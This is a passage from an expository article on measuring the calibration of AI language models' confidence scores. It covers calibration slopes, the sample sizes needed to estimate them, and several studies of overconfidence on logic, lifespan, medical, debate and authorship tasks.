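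Clusters can also differ in their calibration, and then a narrow interval for the average is misleading. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (Barreñada, Campo and colleagues, 2025) tests ADNEX on 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals. The share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72% across hospitals, after the smallest were merged. The paper's methods draw an average calibration curve with two bands around it. The confidence interval shows the uncertainty in the average curve, and it shrinks as the number of hospitals grows. The prediction interval shows where a new hospital's curve is likely to fall, and it stays wide if calibration differs between hospitals.

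For language models, benchmarks can take the place of hospitals. Someone who wants to use a model on new kinds of questions needs the prediction interval, because the average over existing benchmarks may not match the model's calibration on any one of them.

### How many answers a test needs

Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 events and 100 non-events for estimating the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a flexible curve. For confidence scores, the events are right answers and the non-events are wrong answers. A model that is right 97% of the time would need to answer about 6,700 questions to produce the 200 wrong answers recommended for a flexible curve.

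A small validation sample can give an imprecise estimate of the calibration slope. In one simulation, a model was developed on 10,000 patients and tested on two new samples from the same population. The slope was 0.75 in the sample of 100 patients, with a standard error of 0.27, and 1.00 in the sample of 10,000, with a standard error of 0.03.

Calibration curves are even less stable. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model for COVID-19 patients, each with 100 patients. At a predicted risk of 90%, the curves gave observed risks from about 60% to 100%. An analyst who saw only one of these curves could easily have concluded that the model was badly overconfident.

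The thresholds of 100 and 200 are only a starting point, since precision also depends on the spread of the scores. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that even 200 events and 200 non-events can be too few for precise estimates of calibration. They recommend simulation instead. The researcher specifies the expected distribution of the scores in log-odds, generates random outcomes as if the scores were calibrated, and calculates the slope and its confidence interval. The researcher repeats this about 500 times and, if the average interval is too wide, starts again with a larger sample. For a language model, a small pilot run can supply the distribution of scores.

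The slope often determines the sample size for the whole test. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* calculates the sizes needed for a planned test of a COVID-19 model. Estimating the ratio of observed to expected events with the desired precision requires 423 patients, estimating AUROC requires 347, and estimating the slope with a confidence interval 0.3 wide requires 949.

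### What to report

A calibration report should give the average gap or calibration intercept and the slope, each with a confidence interval. It should also show the calibration curve with its interval, and the distribution of the scores separately for right and wrong answers. The distribution shows which parts of the curve are supported by data and whether the scores vary enough for the slope to be meaningful.

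Medical statisticians disagree about how much weight to give the intercept and slope. The measures and plots that Van Calster and colleagues consider essential in their 2024 guidance include the calibration plot, the distribution of predictions for each outcome, AUROC and net benefit, but not the intercept or the slope. They argue that a plot shows when a model overestimates in one range and underestimates in another, which a single number can hide. The earlier paper on the calibration hierarchy recommends reporting the plot and both numbers, but allows researchers to leave out the flexible curve when the sample is small.

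The two positions are compatible if the sample size determines which one applies. The curve shows nearly everything the two numbers do when there are thousands of answers, many of them wrong. With only a few hundred answers, the curve mostly shows noise, and the data can support at most the two numbers.

Confidence intervals are more useful here than significance tests. Van Calster and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes cite a non-significant result from a small sample as proof of good calibration, while in a very large sample a trivial error can be significant. For the 300 answers of profile B, a good report would give an average gap of 0 points (95% interval −5 to +5) and a slope of 0.40 (0.15 to 0.65). The interval for the gap is compatible with a modest error in either direction, and the interval for the slope excludes 1.

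The report should also give the number of distinct questions, the number of answers, the number of wrong answers, and the average gap for each main type of question. It's best to choose the types before looking at the results, because with twenty small groups, some will show a large gap by chance.

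## What the two measures show about language models

Language models are usually overconfident on average, but the size and even the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy depend on the model and the questions. The broadest evidence comes from a preregistered study by Michael and colleagues. Across all eleven models and six question sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, a gap of +9 points.

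Five of the eleven are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six are ordinary chat models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Their makers have since released successors to all eleven.

The gap of +9 points describes hardly any of these models on any particular test. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, for six of the models on four of the question sets:

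| Model | Law-school logic | True-or-false trivia | Reading comprehension | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +55 | +17 | +2 | +3 |
| GPT-4o | +50 | +8 | −14 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +39 | +12 | −14 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +26 | +8 | −16 | −5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1 | +14 | −6 | −2 |
| GPT-o3 | −15 | −3 | −22 | −15 |

The table shows the hard-easy effect described earlier, but the logic questions were not hard for every model. Four models got 95% to 97% right and the other seven got 29% to 45%, so no model scored near the average accuracy of 58.6%. All the severe overconfidence came from those seven. GPT-o3 answered the same 86 questions almost perfectly and was underconfident by 15 points.

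### The lifespan test

In the lifespan test, which Michael and colleagues call LifeEval, the model learns a person's sex and minimum age before guessing the age at death, and the margin for a right answer is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The averages over all the models at the narrowest and widest margins, converted to log-odds, are:

| Margin | Mean confidence | True chance | Log-odds of confidence | Log-odds of true chance |
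|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | −0.65 | −2.24 |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | 1.42 | 2.44 |
| Difference | 46 points | 82 points | 2.07 | 4.68 |

Dividing 4.68 by 2.07 gives the slope of about 2.3 mentioned earlier, so confidence moves less than half as far as it should on the log-odds scale. This slope comes from group averages, and one fitted to individual answers could be much lower.

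Michael and colleagues also measured the effect for each model, by regressing the gap on the difficulty of the question. They defined difficulty as 1 minus the chance that the best possible guess would succeed. Most models guessed close to the best age, with a success rate of 53% to 54% against a possible 56.8%, so each extra point of difficulty lowered their chance of success by about a point. If confidence fell by a point too, the gap would not change and the coefficient would be 0. If confidence did not respond at all, the coefficient would be 1. Subtracting the coefficient from 1 therefore gives roughly the share of a change in difficulty that shows up in confidence:

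| Model | Type | Average gap | Coefficient | Share reflected in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0 points | 0.09 | 91% |
| GPT-o3 | reasoning | 0 points | 0.19 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | −4 points | 0.33 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | chat | +5 points | 0.60 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | chat | +11 points | 0.94 | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | +27 points | 1.00 | 0% |

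GPT-o3 had an average gap of almost zero, but it was somewhat overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. GPT-4o had a modest average gap of +5 points, but its confidence reflected less than half of the change in difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's confidence stayed near 80% however hard the question was.

The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of success averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. For the reasoning models, dividing the squared correlation (0.88) by the slope of confidence on the true chance gives a rough estimate of the linear slope of accuracy on confidence for individual answers. The slope of confidence on the true chance is the share in the table's last column, which averages 0.83 across the five reasoning models, so the estimate is about 1.1. A user who sees a higher score from one of these models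 can expect accuracy to be higher by about the same amount. The chat models differ too much from each other for such an average to be meaningful.

Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from having memorized the true chances in training, since these come from life tables that the US Social Security Administration publishes. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' explanations for signs of memorization. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from GPT-o3, but in almost none from the two Claude Sonnet models. The Sonnet models still had much lower coefficients than most of the chat models, so memorization does not explain the whole difference.

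### Fitted slopes

Few studies of language models fit the regression of correctness on the log-odds of confidence. Shen's study of small open models comes closest, because it uses Platt scaling, which is the same regression. The slope was positive in all 22 combinations of model and question set, but this is a weak result, since a positive slope can be 0.05 or 1.5. In five of the combinations, the AUROC on the test questions was slightly below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to score at least as high as right ones. The slope on those questions was probably close to zero, whatever its sign on the 200 questions used for fitting.

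The reciprocals of the temperatures in the same study can't be read as calibration slopes. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so the temperature also has to compensate for average confidence being too high. For Gemma3-4B, the best temperature was 3.24 on the science questions and 57.8 on the misconception questions in TruthfulQA, with reciprocals of 0.31 and 0.02.

Shen's results also show why larger models look better calibrated. On the science questions, ECE fell from 0.497 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.023 for the largest. Median stated confidence hardly changed, staying between 80% and 100% for every model on both question sets, while accuracy rose from 33.7% to 91.8%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy closed because the larger models gave better answers. Their scores became only slightly better at identifying wrong answers, with AUROC rising from 0.522 to 0.655.

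Shen found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions in the version of TruthfulQA the study used. A model that tends to choose the first option would have scored too well, and the average gap would have made its overconfidence look smaller than it was, so Shen shuffled the options before running the models.

To test whether the scores were good enough to act on, Shen calculated when a model could answer some questions without human review and keep its error rate on them below a limit. The calculation used the 200 labelled questions and allowed a 5% chance that the true error rate was above the limit. Only three of the 22 combinations qualified with a limit of 20%, and none did with a limit of 10%. One of the three, Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, could answer 44% of the questions without review and got 14% of those wrong.

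*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) used regressions to test whether the relation between a model's confidence and its accuracy in grading answers changes with the features of an item. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the alternatives, at 0.197 for small models and 0.142 for large ones. These values do not show whether the scores are too extreme or too bunched. The slope for stated confidence also changed the most with item features, so a single slope for one of these graders would average over items on which confidence relates to accuracy differently.

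### Debate between copies of a model

A change to a system can improve its average gap while making its scores less informative. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of the same model answer a question and state a confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, each copy then read the other nine copies' answers, reasoning and confidence and revised its own answer, over two rounds. In the control condition, the copies revised their answers without seeing the others'. The study used three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The questions were college-level multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems with unusually large numbers.

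The most extreme result came from Ministral on the mathematics problems. After debate, its mean confidence was 98.1% and its accuracy was 14.4%, a gap of almost 84 points. The table compares the two conditions after the last round. The final two columns give the discrimination slope, which is mean confidence on right answers minus mean confidence on wrong ones, in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Gap, alone | Gap, debate | Right minus wrong, alone | Right minus wrong, debate |
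|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | +43.7 | +41.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama, mathematics | +56.0 | +52.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Ministral, mathematics | +60.6 | +83.7 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | +31.3 | +35.2 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama, multiple choice | +43.4 | +40.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Ministral, multiple choice | +34.7 | +39.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Debate reduced the gap between average confidence and accuracy in three of the six rows, but it brought the confidence of right and wrong answers closer together in all six. Judged by calibration-in-the-large alone, debate improved Llama's scores on both sets of questions, although on one set it halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The reductions in the gap were small and came mostly from slightly higher accuracy, not from lower confidence scores.

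The study does not report a calibration slope, but its figures for the first round, before the copies had seen each other's answers, are enough to calculate the linear slope. The linear slope times the discrimination slope equals the squared correlation $r^2$, so

$$\text{linear slope} = \frac{r^2}{\text{discrimination slope}}.$$

| Model | Correlation | Right minus wrong | Linear slope | Scores of exactly 100% |
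|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.083 | 1.6 points | 0.43 | 82% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.166 | 4.6 points | 0.60 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.024 | 1.7 points | 0.03 | 79% |

When Qwen's confidence rose by 10 points, its accuracy rose by about 4. Llama's accuracy hardly rose with its confidence, and the correlation between the two could be due to chance. The slope on the log-odds scale can't be meaningfully estimated here because between 79% and 96% of the scores are exactly 100%. Those scores have infinite log-odds, so the slope would depend almost entirely on how an analyst replaced them.

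These results apply to small models in unguided debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test debates between different models or between copies with assigned roles.

### More confident when wrong

The average gap can also be zero when the scores carry no information. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models on three short texts about happiness, handwritten by students aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each text to its author's age and gender and state a confidence for each match. Most of the 1,081 sessions were matching tasks with slight changes to the wording of the request.

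When the request gave no information about where the texts came from, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time and stated a mean confidence of 64%, so its calibration-in-the-large was almost perfect. But across the four versions of the matching task, its confidence had almost no correlation with its correctness (−0.015).

The next table covers the same four versions. The accuracy figures pool Lee's results for each version. The linear slope is the correlation between confidence and correctness, multiplied by the standard deviation of correctness and divided by the standard deviation of confidence.

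| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Average gap | Correlation | Linear slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68% | 87% | −19 points | +0.12 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 73% | +15 points | −0.14 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 68% | −5 points | −0.02 | −0.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 34% | +39 points | −0.21 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 28% | +56 points | −0.27 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 22% | +66 points | +0.02 | 0.1 |

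Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so their slopes are negative. A user who sent these models' low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would be sending the ones more likely to be right. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate model but was underconfident by 19 points. When Lee asked it for a probability for each of the three possible authors, its first choice was right 99% of the time, but it gave the true author an average probability of only 59%.

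DeepSeek V4's confidence scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 5 points around a mean of 88%, so they could not have been very informative about individual answers. The small spread also makes its slope imprecise. The standard error is about 0.4 even if all 396 answers are treated as independent, and they are not, because every session used the same three texts.

GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol are OpenAI models released about two years apart. When the request gave no source for the texts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from +60 points for GPT-4o to +1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4o tended to be more confident on texts it got wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence roughly matched how often it was right, but its confidence on each text was unrelated to whether it got that text right.

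The study can't show how often negative slopes occur in general, because Lee chose texts that run against stereotype. The 17-year-old's text is formal and hedged, and the 45-year-old's is casual and mentions hockey. Several models treated formal writing as a sign of an older author, and DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's text to an adult in 90% of the trials that gave no source. Testing on misleading cases makes overconfidence more likely, as selected questions do in studies of human confidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since Lee collected the data in July 2026.

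### Medical questions

Two studies have checked models' stated confidence on medical examination questions, which have agreed answers. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination to nine models, all now superseded. Accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 89% for GPT-4o. Every model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 out of 100, so the least accurate models were the most overconfident.

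The stated scores were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.70. GPT-3.5 stated a confidence of at least 98 for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. The probability that the same models assigned to the answer's letter did much better, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87. For GPT-4o, Bentegeac and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong for each kind of score:

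| GPT-4o's score | Accuracy above the threshold | Accuracy below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | 79% |
| Token probability | 98% | 66% |

The token probabilities were high for almost every answer, and they were generally overconfident too. For GPT-4o, the best threshold rounds to 100%. Because these scores discriminate well but are bunched near certainty, recalibration could make them useful. The study does not fit a slope, so it does not show how much the scores would have to change.

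*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that token scores contain information about individual answers beyond the difficulty of the question. Kumaran and colleagues showed models simple images and asked, for example, which of two patches had the higher contrast. When there are two possible answers, the difference between their raw scores is the log-odds of the model's confidence. They regressed correctness on this difference, with a separate intercept for each level of difficulty. For Qwen 2.5 7B, higher confidence went with higher accuracy even among images of equal difficulty. On the contrast task, difficulty alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, and adding confidence raised this to 0.926. The coefficient in this regression is not a calibration slope, because the separate intercepts remove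 the part of the relation between confidence and correctness that comes from difficulty.

Stated confidence often doesn't reflect this information. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of score in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The average correlation between them across individual questions was 0.135. Many models stated nearly the same high number for every question, so their stated confidence could reflect little of the difference between questions.

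The second medical study tested newer models. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
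| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The average gap can't be larger than ECE in either direction, so Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an ECE of 0.06, could have an average gap anywhere from −6 to +6 points. ECE doesn't determine the slope either, because the same value could come from scores that are uniformly too high, too spread out or too bunched.

Some of the ECE is also due to chance. Each value is an average over specialties with 100 questions each. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time and always stated 90% would have an average ECE of about 0.024 on 100 questions. If it spread its answers evenly over scores of 85%, 90% and 95%, in three separate bins, its average ECE would be about 0.04. The best-calibrated specialty in the study had an average ECE of 0.041, which is hardly distinguishable from perfect calibration. The worst, social and preventive medicine, had an average of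 0.141, and its reliability diagrams showed overconfidence.

Both overconfidence and underconfidence raise ECE, so Boie and colleagues are mistaken to say that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one in ten answers is confidently wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 85% confidence has an ECE of 0.10, but only one in twenty of its answers is wrong.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was underconfident overall but overconfident in one kind of case. In most conditions it answered every question correctly with a mean confidence between 75% and 85%. When a case combined moderate signs of Alzheimer-type disease with conflicting information, accuracy fell to 44.4% while confidence stayed at 72.8%. The drop is plausible because features of dementia and depression overlap, but the condition had only nine trials,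 and the model got four right. If its true accuracy had been 72.8%, it would get four or fewer right about 7% of the time.

### Answers framed as the model's own

The way a researcher presents an answer when asking for a score can alone change the average gap. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They presented each of the four options separately and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. The same option text appeared in the model's own earlier reply in one version and in the user's message in the other.

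The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own:

| How the model gave its score | Average rise in confidence | Average rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying that the answer is true | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

Exactly one option in four is correct under either framing, so the gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers grows by the same amount as mean confidence. For stated percentages and phrases, ECE rose by almost the same amount as confidence, which is what happens when scores are too high at nearly every level under both framings. The effect is therefore mostly a shift in the average, but it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the slope also changed.

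The shift varied a great deal between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35 points for the larger Qwen model. Some of the scores could not have been sensible probabilities, even considered without the comparison. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.71 for stated percentages in the ordinary chat format. Only a quarter of the options were correct, so an ECE that high is possible only if the confidences for the four options added up to more than 180% on average.

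These scores are event probabilities for all four options, three of which are wrong. A high average here means the model tends to accept whatever answer is proposed. This average may overstate how much framing matters for the answer a model would choose.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence score, a simple remedy that requires no retraining. This does not remove the larger cause of miscalibration they found, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. On the probabilities of the answer letters, that training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised ECE by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE. Zhang and colleagues also found higher ECE in models with this training (0.287) than in models without it (0.191).

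The framing effect makes it harder to compare the studies above. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for the answer and the confidence in the same reply. Boie and colleagues put the answer into a second prompt and asked the model to rate "the proposed answer", which is closer to the user's framing. Both studies tested GPT-4o, but on different questions, so its results can't isolate the effect of the prompt. For one of their six question sets, Michael and colleagues supplied the answers, 52% of them correct, and told each model that the answers were its own. Claude Sonnet 4's mean confidence in these answers was 96%, and GPT-o3's was 54%.
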